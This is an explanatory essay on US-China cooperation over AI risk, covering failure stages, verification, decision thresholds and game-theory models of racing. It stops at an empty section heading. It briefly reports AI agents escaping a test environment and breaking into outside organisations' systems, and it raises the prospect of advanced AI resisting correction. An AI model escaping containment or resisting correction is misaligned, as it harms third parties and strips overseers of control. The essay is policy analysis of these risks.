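# Feasibility and timing of international cooperation on dangerous technologies

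## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

International cooperation on a dangerous technology means any arrangement between states about it, from regular talks to shared limits and joint control. Governments have tried to cooperate on atomic energy, on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and, more recently, on artificial intelligence (AI). The debate about cooperation on AI is mostly about the United States and China, which build the most advanced systems and regard each other as rivals.

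By December 2026 few people expected the US and Chinese governments to agree soon to restrain AI, but they disagreed about what followed from that. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, writes that the "prevailing assumption" is that cooperation with Beijing on the risks of frontier AI (the most capable systems at a given time) is impossible. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, calls cooperation on AI "near impossible" and thinks durable governance may come only after a crisis, once inaction is plainly worse for governments than coordination. Others would try despite the poor odds. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, rated the chances of China joining a global pause "very low" and added "but we should try", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026).

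So two people can give cooperation the same low odds and recommend opposite policies. They can also disagree about timing. Advocates of early engagement want to approach rivals before a technology is mature, widely held or built into military plans, while people who expect cooperation only after a crisis have less reason to hurry. Quite often, the two people are also estimating the odds of different things.

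### Forms of cooperation

The loosest form of cooperation is talks without commitments, either periodic meetings between officials or meetings between scholars and former officials, known as Track II. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, argues that even these talks are useful between rivals, because leaders who know nothing about the other side's testing and safeguards will assume the worst.

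An incident channel is a standing line through which governments warn each other of serious AI incidents. A recent incident at OpenAI illustrates the need. AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of a testing environment and got into the internal systems of outside organisations. Singer (2026) points out in *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain* that Beijing would want an explanation from Washington if the next accidental victim were a Chinese company, and Washington would want one from Beijing if the roles were reversed.

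Shared safety research and standards require more, since engineers have to show each other, for example, how they test whether a model can design a pathogen or evade its operators. The United States set a precedent during the Cold War when it gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

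These arrangements leave states free to build what they want, whereas the parties to a limiting agreement accept restrictions on what they build, test or use. A pause stops a defined kind of AI development for a time, and a slowdown lowers its pace. Limits can also be narrow. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Amodei's bare minimum is an agreement that neither the US nor China will use AI to develop biological weapons.

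The most extensive form of cooperation is joint control, in which states would hand authority over advanced AI to an international agency or confine the most advanced research to a single shared project. This would follow the model of the Acheson-Lilienthal and Baruch Plans of 1946 for atomic energy.

Whether cooperation is "infeasible" depends on which of these the word describes, and people who disagree completely about treaties can still agree about a hotline. Sheehan, who works on Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, thinks that binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably out of reach for now, but in the same article he recommends official talks and limited exchanges about testing. Chatham House's most negative conclusion is also about enforceable agreements. An opinion article in the Chinese state-run newspaper China Daily proposed joint work on detecting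 risks, evaluating models and responding to incidents, and set shared rules aside.

The terms and timing of an agreement also matter. Salib (2026) says in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, but he thinks American pressure could help bring about a mutual one. Singer (2026) argues in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that a serious exchange about extreme risks was out of reach in 2024, when the Chinese delegation mainly wanted relief from export controls. He argues that it had become possible by 2026, after Chinese researchers had begun testing for the same dangers.

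None of this shows that the ambitious proposals are feasible. The easy forms of cooperation may be easy because they restrain nobody. Sheehan concedes that his modest programme "might well prove insufficient", and Singer warns that governments which settle only what they can agree on today may lock themselves into rules that soon become outdated as the technology advances.

### Four places where an effort can fail

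Talks may never open, even after governments agree to hold them. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to restart official AI talks, but after many delays, AI had become one item in a meeting on trade and other issues by 20 September, according to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026).

Talks may begin but produce no written agreement. Paul Triolo, an analyst at the advisory firm DGA, told Forlini in September that any agreement was "a long way" off because the two countries had no common baseline on the role of government, which models to test or how to test them. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had said a few days earlier that a deal would be "like a one-page document". Both could be right, since a one-page agreement could be written quickly if it left out the issues Triolo listed.

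A signed agreement may not last, because one party may cheat or a new government may withdraw. Amodei doubted that states would agree to a pause, and doubted even more that they would succeed in "keeping it in place for an extended period" (The News International, *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China*, 2026).

Finally, the parties may fully comply with an agreement and still not get what they wanted from it. Rendall and colleagues raise this problem for limits on AI development. They expect that, in the long run, better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, on widely available hardware. Every state could then honour a cap on specialised chips without preventing the danger.

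The chances at these four stages multiply. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each stage has an even chance of success once the one before it has succeeded. Talks then open half the time, but an agreement that achieves its purpose comes about only once in sixteen attempts:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 6%

Two forecasters who say 50% and 6% may hold the same view of the world but be forecasting different stages of cooperation. The chance of reaching each stage also depends on what the agreement says. Negotiators can make a text easier to agree on by making it vague, but this also makes it less likely to do any good.

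Feasibility, strictly defined, is the likelihood that states would reach an agreement and keep it if they seriously tried. Whether they will try is a separate question, though sceptics often confuse the two. Chatham House, for instance, observes that the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI industry by treaty when it can regulate at home. This is a good reason to expect that Washington will not make a serious offer, but weaker evidence about what would happen if it did.

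### Why rivals find restraint hard

When one state takes steps for its own safety, another may feel less safe, and the second state's reaction then seems to confirm the first one's fears. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma. American export controls on advanced AI chips are a current example. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) describes an essay in which Amodei defends the controls as protection against a Chinese lead that he says would endanger the world. Forlini reports that in China, both the controls and American calls for a slowdown look like attempts to preserve America's lead. Rendall and colleagues see no clear sign that China is racing towards superintelligence, and they worry that American talk of a race could start one.

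Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. For example, inspectors might visit a data centre and compare the work its chips are doing with what the owner declared. Verification can replace much of the trust that people tend to think an agreement needs. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that restraint makes sense for each side only when it is confident enough that the other is also constrained, and that two governments can have this confidence without trusting each other.

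Compliance with an AI agreement is difficult to check, partly because AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. Rendall and colleagues add that current assessments of what AI systems can do are imprecise and often wrong. Checking also exposes secrets. According to Chatham House, China cannot accept outside access to its training processes or to confidential model weights. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model.

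Breakout means leaving or breaking an agreement quickly enough to gain an advantage before others can respond. Imagine that two states agree to stop training larger models, but one keeps its engineers on call and its data centres ready. If it could restart in secret and build a decisive lead in four months, while its rival needed three months to notice and three more to respond, the agreement would reward cheating. If the rival needed only one month for each, cheating would gain very little. The risk of breakout therefore depends heavily on how fast a lead in AI can grow. Some researchers expect an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems speed up the building of better AI systems, and this could suddenly give one state a decisive advantage. Others, as Rendall and colleagues note, think that spies would soon erase any such lead.

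A dual-use technology has both peaceful and harmful uses, so possession alone does not reveal intent. A model that finds a flaw in a bank's software is as useful to a thief as to the engineer who will repair it. Safety work can also be dual-use. Sheehan says that in some areas there is a fine line between working out how to test for a dangerous capability and working out how to build it. He would weigh the gain in safety against the gain in capability. If a technique made a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable, he would probably want even an adversary to adopt it.

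Compute is the computing power that trains and runs AI, and it comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres. People who design limits on AI often begin with compute because large data centres, unlike software, are hard to copy or hide, and few companies can supply them. Chatham House names Nvidia and TSMC for the chips and Amazon, Google and Microsoft for the cloud services. A rule that made those five firms report their largest customers would cover much of the world's advanced AI. It is less clear how much a shortage of compute holds back AI development, since Sheehan finds Chinese researchers "incredibly inventive" with far less of it than their American counterparts.

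### Why a government might want an agreement

One reason is misuse by third parties. A model that helps terrorists make a deadly pathogen, or helps hackers attack the systems behind financial markets, threatens both countries wherever its developer is. Singer rests much of his case for cooperation on this threat, and preventing such misuse is probably the easiest interest for rivals to share.

War is another. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would push states to automate military decisions, perhaps including nuclear ones, and would leave each side unsure who was ahead. A state that feared a rival's decisive lead might attack first. They have doubts about the risk of such an attack, since China and the United States both have nuclear weapons and their leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction.

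Another risk is loss of control over an AI system. Developers cannot yet be sure that a system will pursue the goals they meant to give it, and one far more capable than its operators might resist correction. In a race, each developer has less time to work on the problem and more reason to skip precautions. No state gains if its rival loses control of such a system, so even bitter competitors have some motive to share a solution.

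The size of these risks is disputed. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence. Some critics distrust the people giving the warnings. Brosi Babic, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, told Forlini that Amodei's essay was "self-serving editorializing" from a company whose lead was shrinking. In September 2026 Trump wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the American debate "fear-mongering".

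This dispute affects feasibility because governments that see little danger have little reason to accept inspectors or give up a lead. Chatham House holds that international agreements cannot proceed without a shared basic assessment of the risk.

### The kinds of evidence

Arguments about decision under uncertainty address the December quarrel over what a low chance of success implies, given the downsides of an attempt and the value of succeeding. They don't provide an estimate of that chance. Formal models and role-playing exercises of a rivalry can identify the conditions under which a party would gain by cheating, so they bear mostly on whether an agreement would hold. A model's results depend on the payoffs its builder assumes, and role-players don't face the consequences that national leaders would.

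Historical cases involve real stakes, and private papers can reveal what leaders were thinking. The efforts to control atomic energy after 1944, the later nuclear talks, and the treaties on biological and chemical weapons include failures at all four stages and some successes. But there are few such cases, and nobody can rerun them to see whether an earlier offer would have changed the outcome. Comparing many agreements provides a larger sample and can link a feature such as inspection to whether states comply. These comparisons mostly cover agreements that states reached, though, so they omit any that nobody proposed because everyone judged them impossible.

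Technical studies of verification can establish whether anyone could check a given limit on AI, but not whether Beijing or Washington would admit the inspectors, which is a political question. The record of AI diplomacy since 2023 is the most direct evidence, but it is short. Most of it concerns opening talks and wording texts, because governments have had little time to keep or break what they agreed.

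## Whether to try before judging an agreement impossible

### Feasibility as success when tried

To call an agreement infeasible is to predict that governments would probably fail if they tried to reach it. Geoffrey Brennan and Nicholas Southwood defended this view in *Feasibility in Action and Attitude* (2007), arguing that something is feasible for a person who would be reasonably likely to succeed if they tried. This is stricter than possibility. Someone with no medical training could conceivably perform a heart operation by luck, but nearly every attempt would kill the patient, so the operation isn't feasible for them. Feasibility also doesn't depend on whether people will try. Walking ten miles tomorrow is feasible for most healthy adults, even though very few will do it, because they would probably succeed if they tried.

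Pablo Gilabert and Holly Lawford-Smith developed the idea for politics in *Political Feasibility* (2012). They separate hard constraints, such as the laws of logic and physics, from soft constraints, such as institutions, economic conditions and culture. Hard constraints rule an outcome out, while soft constraints only make success less likely and can change. No law of nature prevents the United States and China from capping the size of their data centres, so people who call such a cap infeasible must mean that soft constraints make it very unlikely. They should then say roughly how unlikely it is and whether the constraints could loosen.

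No rival has refused an agreement that no government has proposed. Diplomats may avoid the subject because they know things about Beijing that outsiders don't, in which case their silence is weak evidence that an offer would fail. They could also be silent because of lobbying at home, or because they believe everyone already knows the answer.

The account is harder to apply when success depends on two governments. If Washington and Beijing both sincerely wanted a pause, they would already have overcome most of the difficulty, so calling the pause feasible on that assumption establishes little. A US president can decide only what the United States does. For a president, trying means making an offer, and the chance of success depends partly on how likely Xi is to accept it. A likely refusal from Beijing therefore makes an agreement less feasible.

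Philosophers have a standard objection to defining ability by what happens when someone tries. A man with a severe phobia might easily pick up a spider if he tried, yet be unable to make himself try. Governments may face a similar obstacle. If any president who offered China a pause would lose his own party's support, telling him that the offer would probably work is not much use. Advocates who accept this have to change American politics first, and they should include the odds of doing so when they estimate the chances of an agreement.

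Advocates of an agreement can say after any failure that the attempt wasn't serious, and then no evidence would ever count against them. To avoid this, they would have to say in advance what a serious attempt includes, such as a negotiator with the authority to commit the government and a written text that offers the other side something it wants.

Sceptics have a better objection: people often know something will fail without trying it. Engineers can reject a design for a perpetual motion machine without building it, and a bank can turn down a borrower based on how similar borrowers behaved. Similarly, a government may judge an offer hopeless from its rival's interests, the rival's conduct in earlier negotiations and the fate of similar proposals. This is correct, and it is consistent with the conditional account.

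How confidently we can judge an agreement impossible depends on how closely past cases resemble the new one. The evidence can go out of date quickly, as Singer's account of the change in Chinese attitudes between 2024 and 2026 suggests. A sceptic who points to past failures should count only real attempts, because ten years in which nobody made an offer provide no data on whether one would have been accepted.

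### When a small chance is worth taking

Suppose the sceptics are right that the odds are poor. The attempt may still be worthwhile, depending on what a government stands to gain and lose. Let B be the benefit of success and c the cost of the attempt, which the government pays whatever happens. Let h be the extra harm if the attempt fails, and p the chance that it succeeds. Compared with not trying, the expected gain is:

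pB − (1 − p)h − c

This is positive, and trying pays, when:

p > (c + h) / (B + h)

If B = 100 and c = 1, in any units, and failure does little extra harm, say h = 2, the threshold is 3/102, or about 3%. If h = 10, it is 11/110, or 10%. A 5% chance of success would justify trying in the first case but is well below the threshold in the second. The table adds two more levels of harm and a last column in which success is worth ten times as much.

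| Extra harm from failure (h) | Threshold when B = 100 | Expected gain at a 5% chance, B = 100 | Threshold when B = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | +4.0 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 2.9% | +2.1 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 10% | −5.5 | 1.1% |
| 50 | 34% | −43.5 | 4.9% |

The numbers are invented, but they show how two advisers who both say 5% can disagree about whether to try, because one thinks failure would be an embarrassment and the other thinks it would be a disaster.

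High stakes favour an attempt when they raise the benefit of success faster than the harm from failure, but the two tend to grow together. The last column therefore gives less support than it appears to give to advocates, who usually think the stakes are enormous. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. If he is right, an agreement that removed the danger of a race would be very valuable, but so would the lead that a country lost by trusting a rival who cheated. Multiplying both B and h by ten in the harsher case only lowers the threshold from 10% to 9.2%.

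The rule also compares trying with everything the government would have done otherwise. If talks with China used up the political support for safety rules at home, c would include the value of those rules.

A failed attempt can also teach a government something. If the lesson is worth v, it offsets part of the harm, so h − v replaces h in the formula. With h at 10 and v at 6, the threshold drops from 10% to about 4.8%, and a 5% chance of success is just enough to justify trying.

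The lesson has value only if it can change what the government does next. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 10% chance that Beijing is persuadable, and that a persuadable Beijing would accept a given offer half the time. The offer then has a 5% chance of success. If Beijing refuses, the probability that it is persuadable falls to about 5.3%, and a second identical offer would have a 2.6% chance. That is below the threshold even in the mild case, so Washington should stop making the offer.

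This is useful to know, but advocates who say a failure would be instructive are usually hoping for a refusal with reasons. If Chinese negotiators rejected inspectors in their data centres but showed some interest in a cap on chip purchases, a revised offer might have much better odds than the original. A specific proposal is more likely to get that kind of answer than a general appeal for restraint. A bad enough failure can reduce the next attempt's chances, and then v is negative.

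### How pessimism can fulfil itself

The chance of an agreement is the chance that someone tries multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. If an attempt would succeed one time in five, but pessimism leads governments to try only one time in twenty, they will reach an agreement 1% of the time, and observers will say that the pessimists were right. *America First*, a newsletter article about slowing AI, notes in passing that people who know how hard global coordination is "might be inclined not to try at all".

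Pessimism can also make an attempt less likely to succeed. Governments that expect no agreement have little reason to pay engineers to work out how to inspect a data centre, or to keep officials who know their counterparts in Beijing. If a crisis later makes both sides want a deal, they will lack the inspection methods and contacts they need to write one. Each side may also take the other's lack of interest as a sign that it has decided to race.

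In *An easy coordination problem?* (2026), Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, asks what is supposed to make coordination difficult. She begins with four men who say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk while they build it: Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei. She asks whether a mutual pause would really not happen if these four talked and decided they wanted one. They are rich and powerful, and she points out that one of them has been a world team champion at the board game Diplomacy. She thinks they could probably win over the other people they needed and work out how to police the pause.

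One of those other people is the leader of China, and she lists the possible obstacles. Perhaps none of the four has his phone number, or he won't talk to them. Perhaps he is beyond reason or incentives, would build AI no matter how dangerous it was to his own country, or wants nothing they have. She plainly finds none of this convincing, and she suspects that the four are not "bringing their A game".

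Her post is short and mostly questions, and it contains no evidence that Xi would agree to anything. It is valuable because she asks pessimists to name the obstacle. "Geopolitics" is too vague to test or fix, whereas "Xi refuses to discuss it" could turn out to be false, and "we have nothing he wants" is a problem a negotiator can work on.

Grace's weakest assumption is probably that the heads of AI companies could bring their governments along. Events have partly tested it. AsiaOne reports that in September Altman and Musk endorsed an essay in which Amodei called for slower development. By early December, according to The News International, Trump had rejected calls for a pause on the grounds that restrictions would give China an edge. So three of the four men Grace had in mind publicly agreed on the general direction, but this didn't persuade the president. However, Grace wanted them to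 plan a pause together and take it to Beijing, which is much more than endorsing an essay.

### Amodei's change of position

Amodei's position shifted somewhat during 2026. In January, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He thought that the recipe for powerful AI was too simple to suppress, and that if one company held back, others would build it nearly as fast. If all the companies in democracies held back, he thought authoritarian countries would carry on. Given how valuable the technology was to them, and with no meaningful way to enforce a deal, he wrote, "I don't see how we could possibly convince them to stop."

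His alternative was to deny those countries chips and the equipment for making them. This would delay them by a few years, and democracies could use the delay to build AI more carefully while still staying ahead. He added that even this was proving difficult because there was so much money to be made from AI.

By June he wanted a coalition of democracies whose members would share chips with each other, keep them from outsiders and adopt compatible safety rules. Other countries could join if they met the coalition's standards, and ideally all of them would, but the plan left little room for bargaining with China as an equal.

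Anthropic also published a report that month on AI systems that build their own successors. According to Fudan University (2026), it called on the major AI laboratories to slow down or temporarily pause. The same analysis notes that the company had reportedly filed for a stock market listing a few days earlier, at a valuation near $1 trillion, and that outside observers connected the filing with the report. Whether or not they were right, people in the rival country can take any offer from a company for marketing.

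The larger change came in September, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI companies had to slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons. Since about the summer, AI had been speeding up its own development. And the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems had persuaded him that a more capable swarm with similar faults could do catastrophic damage, perhaps within 6 to 12 months. He proposed a plan in three steps:

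- Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
- Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments attempt to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible".

He also explained why he had not wanted a slowdown in 2023. Researchers would have had little use for the extra time, because the models they had then were too weak for them to learn much about the dangers of later ones. Now he thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, which meant that B in the decision rule had gone up.

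In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", although he wanted the United States to pursue coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. On 6 December he wrote that neither Anthropic nor the American industry should pause alone, but that he would support a verifiable global pause that included China, according to International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026). In that post he rated the chances "very low" and said "we should try". Beijing answered with a general call for global governance of AI.

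The November and December statements conflict less than they seem to. In November, one of his reasons against pausing was that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and a pause that verifiably bound China would remove that reason. His other reasons, the benefits of AI and his belief that people can build it safely, still count against a long halt, which may be why he talks about gaining a year or two.

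In January he could not see how anyone would persuade China, and in December he still thought it very unlikely. But he had changed his mind about how much the time would be worth and whether poor odds were a reason not to ask. His approach also limits what the United States would lose if the attempt failed, since it would give up nothing until China was bound as well.

He expects, or at least considers more realistic, a "global slowdown" from several causes at once. Democracies would regulate their own companies. Export controls, better security at the laboratories and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) would hold China back enough to let democracies slow down. China would also slow itself down a little because the Communist Party sees AI as a political threat. A small amount of negotiated restraint would cover matters such as incident hotlines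 and the most horrific military uses.

Most of this doesn't require China to sign an agreement, which is its main appeal. But for it to succeed, the US government would have to regulate an industry that the president doesn't want to hold back, the controls would have to work, and the Chinese government would have to restrain its companies for its own reasons.

Slowing China may also make the pause harder to negotiate. Anthropic has argued for tighter controls on computing power so that democracies can have a "commanding lead" by 2028, and has warned that the opportunity to "lock in that lead" may not last. Salib thinks China will never agree to a permanent lead for the United States. The controls may make Beijing readier to bargain, since it would gain from their removal, but they may also convince Beijing that the bargaining is a trick. Amodei's plan depends on the controls slowing China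 without creating that suspicion.

### The case for a halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), want governments to stop the development of superintelligence altogether. In *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, an online supplement to the book, they reject a joint international project as an alternative. They argue that nobody knows how to build such a system safely, and that pooling the world's researchers doesn't help with that.

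They also point out that a joint project would need a ban everywhere else to give its researchers enough time. Governments would therefore have to agree on both the ban and the project, even though a joint project can look like the moderate option.

The head of an international institute might also have to turn down thousands of promising research proposals, for decades, while scientists promised him a cure for cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that many officials could do this. As examples, they cite the Chernobyl operators, who went ahead with a dangerous safety test in 1986 after three earlier attempts, and NASA, which launched the space shuttle Challenger after three delays. They admit that they know less about bureaucracies than about machine intelligence. A ban would also need officials who could keep saying no, although they would have a simpler rule to defend.

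If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a rival who cheats on an agreement and wins the race dies along with everyone else. A failed attempt at an agreement would therefore lose very little, while a successful one would be worth nearly everything. Under the decision rule, almost any chance of success above zero would justify trying.

The conclusion depends on how sure they are. A government that gives their view a one-in-ten chance of being right has to consider the other nine cases, in which a country that stopped while its rival carried on might lose something. The agreement they are asking for would also be the hardest to keep, since it might have to last for decades.

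Amodei disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about the danger. He thinks that the right choices can make the risks very small, and that giving up AI's benefits would be a serious loss. In September a television interviewer asked him about a bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar that would ban superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years. He replied that a complete ban was the wrong direction because people would never get the medical breakthroughs, according to Long Yue's (龙玥) Chinese account of the interview, *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发*. Yudkowsky and Soares do think that humanity should eventually build smarter-than-human AI, so they and Amodei disagree partly about how long people can wait.

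### What a failed attempt could cost

We have so far treated h as a single number, but sceptics have at least four different harms in mind, some easier to avoid than others.

Trying for an agreement can create false reassurance. A summit or a signed text can make it look as if someone is dealing with a danger, and legislators may then drop domestic rules that would have done more good. Yudkowsky and Soares fear an extreme version of this, in which an institute carries on the dangerous research with official assurances that it is safe.

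Advocates of trying can answer that governments don't have to wait for a treaty before acting. Amodei says the steps of his plan need not come strictly in order, and Anthropic committed itself to outside evaluators without asking China for anything. An attempt that fails openly is also unlikely to give anyone false reassurance. A weak or vague agreement could be worse than an open failure, because after months of negotiation politicians have good reason to present it as a strong one.

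Trying also risks making concessions for nothing. The government that is keener to talk may offer something to get a meeting, such as relaxed export controls, and the other side can accept it and let the talks run on. The risk is real, since the Chinese delegation mainly wanted relief from those controls in 2024. The usual reply, which Amodei shares, is that the United States should give up nothing until China gives up something too. Salib goes further and argues that Washington must be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. Such a threat would make a one-sided concession less likely, but it could also harden the suspicion that restraint is a way of keeping China behind.

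Sceptics worry most often that if American companies slow down while diplomats talk, Chinese companies can use the time to catch up. Leavy (2026) makes this complaint in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, and Trump's objection to a pause is much the same.

But talking and slowing down are separate decisions. The United States could negotiate for a year without delaying any training runs, and a pause that begins only when China's does gives China no extra time. The objection applies much more strongly to a country that slows down first and hopes its rival will follow.

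Even then, the size of the harm is open to dispute. *America First* asks whether the United States could slow down alone, on the grounds that no other country can produce a frontier model. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead would cover, how long it would last and how a slightly better model would bring military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. These are fair questions, and the answers would largely determine h. A few months' delay would do little harm if a lead of that length matters little, but Leavy's complaint is serious if such a lead is decisive.

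The worst outcome is a sham agreement that only one side keeps. The honest party falls behind and may not find out for years. The Soviet Union, for example, ran a large secret biological weapons programme while it belonged to the treaty that banned such weapons. Wagman proposes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which helps only if the brakes work and somebody can see the warning signs.

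The harm from a sham also arises late. Take the earlier illustration in which an effort has an even chance at each of four stages, and suppose that the harm is 0 if talks never open, 2 if they produce no text, 30 if the other side breaks the agreement and 10 if everyone complies but the danger remains. A broken agreement is the result of only one attempt in eight, yet it accounts for about three quarters of the expected harm:

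(0.5 × 0) + (0.25 × 2) + (0.125 × 30) + (0.0625 × 10) ≈ 4.9

With B = 100 and c = 1, the attempt is barely worth making, with a gain of about 0.4. If inspections caught cheating early enough to cut the harm of a broken agreement from 30 to 10, the gain would rise to about 2.9, even if the inspections didn't make an agreement more likely.

Most of this harm comes from signing an agreement and only indirectly from trying to reach one, because a government that opens talks can still refuse to sign a text it has no way to check. But refusing gets harder as a summit approaches, because a leader who has promised a deal will want to come home with one.

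## What models and exercises say about agreements between rivals

A government considering an agreement needs to know when its rival would gain by cheating. Analysts can work this out with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The answer is precise once they have put numbers on the outcomes, but most of the disagreement is about which numbers to use.

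### When cheating pays

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, from July 2026, applied the phrase to a petition in which more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to back an international system for slowing AI, because no laboratory could risk slowing down alone.

Suppose two states must each choose between restraint and racing. If both choose restraint, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, since it yields 5 instead of 3 against a restrained rival and 1 instead of 0 against a racing one. Both states therefore race and get 1, although both would have preferred 3.

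They can do better if they face the same choice again and again. Each state can promise to restrain until the other one races, and to race forever after that. Let δ be the weight a state puts on the next round compared with the present one. It is low if the state is impatient or doubts that there will be a next round. Restraint brings 3 in every round, while cheating brings 5 once and 1 from then on, so restraint pays when:

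3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ / (1 − δ)

This simplifies to δ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5. A state that cares at least half as much about the next round as about this one will keep the agreement, provided the rounds have no known end. If both sides know which round is the last, both will cheat in it because nobody can punish them afterward. They then have nothing to lose by cheating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so both cheat from the start.

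Slow detection also weakens the agreement. If the rival takes three rounds to discover cheating, the cheater collects 5 three times before punishment starts. The condition becomes δ³ ≥ 0.5, so the weight must be at least about 0.79.

This assumes that the victim can still punish the cheater afterwards. Suppose instead that cheating has a chance d of giving the cheater a decisive advantage, even if the rival discovers it after one round, and that this advantage earns the cheater 5 in every later round. Restraint then pays only when δ(1 − d) ≥ 0.5. If d is a quarter, δ must be at least 0.67. If d is a half or more, restraint doesn't pay, however patient the rivals are.

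This is roughly why Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called a safety treaty "fanciful" in 2024. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 online post, quotes him arguing that breakout was too tempting because a country months behind might never catch up.

Patience can make agreements harder to reach, even when punishment works. The political scientist James Fearon pointed out in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) that states have to settle the terms of an agreement before they can enforce it, and that terms that will last a long time are worth fighting over. Suppose an agreement is worth 4 a year to a state, and the state could get terms worth 5 a year by holding out for one more year. If the agreement will last three years, the state loses 4 by holding out and gains only 3, so it signs. If the agreement will last twenty years, the state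 still loses 4 but gains 20, so it holds out. The other side can make the same calculation, so the talks drag on.

So rivals who expect to deal with each other for a long time can enforce an agreement, but that same expectation can stop them from reaching one. Salib's point that China won't accept permanent second place is an AI version of this problem. The more an agreement seems likely to settle permanently who leads, the harder both governments will bargain over it.

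### When restraint depends on confidence

In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can catch a hare alone. The table compares one version of this game with the prisoner's dilemma.

| What happens | Payoff in the prisoner's dilemma | Payoff in the stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 | 4 |
| The state races alone | 5 | 3 |
| Both race | 1 | 2 |
| The state restrains alone | 0 | 0 |

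In the stag hunt, a state has no reason to cheat a partner that keeps the agreement, because it gets 4 if both hold back and 3 if it races alone. It races only if it fears that the other side will. If both race, each gets 2, and a state that holds back alone gets 0. A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability p therefore expects 4p from restraint and 3p + 2(1 − p) from racing. Restraint is at least as good as racing when p is two-thirds or more.

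A state needs less confidence that its rival will show restraint if it would suffer less from restraining itself alone. If that outcome were worth 1 instead of 0, a 50% chance would be enough. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI systems more resilient and prepare to counter whatever weapons a rival develops with AI. The paper presents this as an alternative to both winning the race and slowing it. But a country that could survive a rival's lead would also risk less by agreeing to a slowdown.

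Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the dilemma's severity depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. If they can tell, a frightened state can buy defences without alarming its neighbours, and a state that buys offensive weapons reveals its aggressive intentions. If they can't, every purchase looks like a threat. The situation is most dangerous when attackers have the advantage and nobody can tell the two kinds of weapon apart. AI certainly has the second problem because it is dual-use, but experts disagree about whether it favours attackers.

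Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that inspections often can't give rivals confidence in an agreement. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) summarises their reasoning: inspectors must see enough to be sure that a state is complying, but not so much that they threaten its security. For example, if inspectors need to see 40% of a weapons programme to be sure, and would know enough to attack it at 60%, an agreement that lets them see half will work. If they instead need to see 70% to be sure, no level of access works, and both sides may prefer to pay for an arms race.

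Vaynman and Tristan Volpe later argued that this problem is worst for technologies whose military and civilian uses look alike and which are used throughout a country's economy and armed forces. Katzke and Futerman accept that this makes arms control for AI in general unlikely. They think superintelligence could be an exception, since a project to build it would need unusually large data centres and no economy would depend on it yet. They concede that better algorithms could shrink these projects, or developers might learn to spread them over many sites. The exception also looks doubtful if companies reach superintelligence by gradually improving products they already sell widely.

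### How the fear of losing control changes the game

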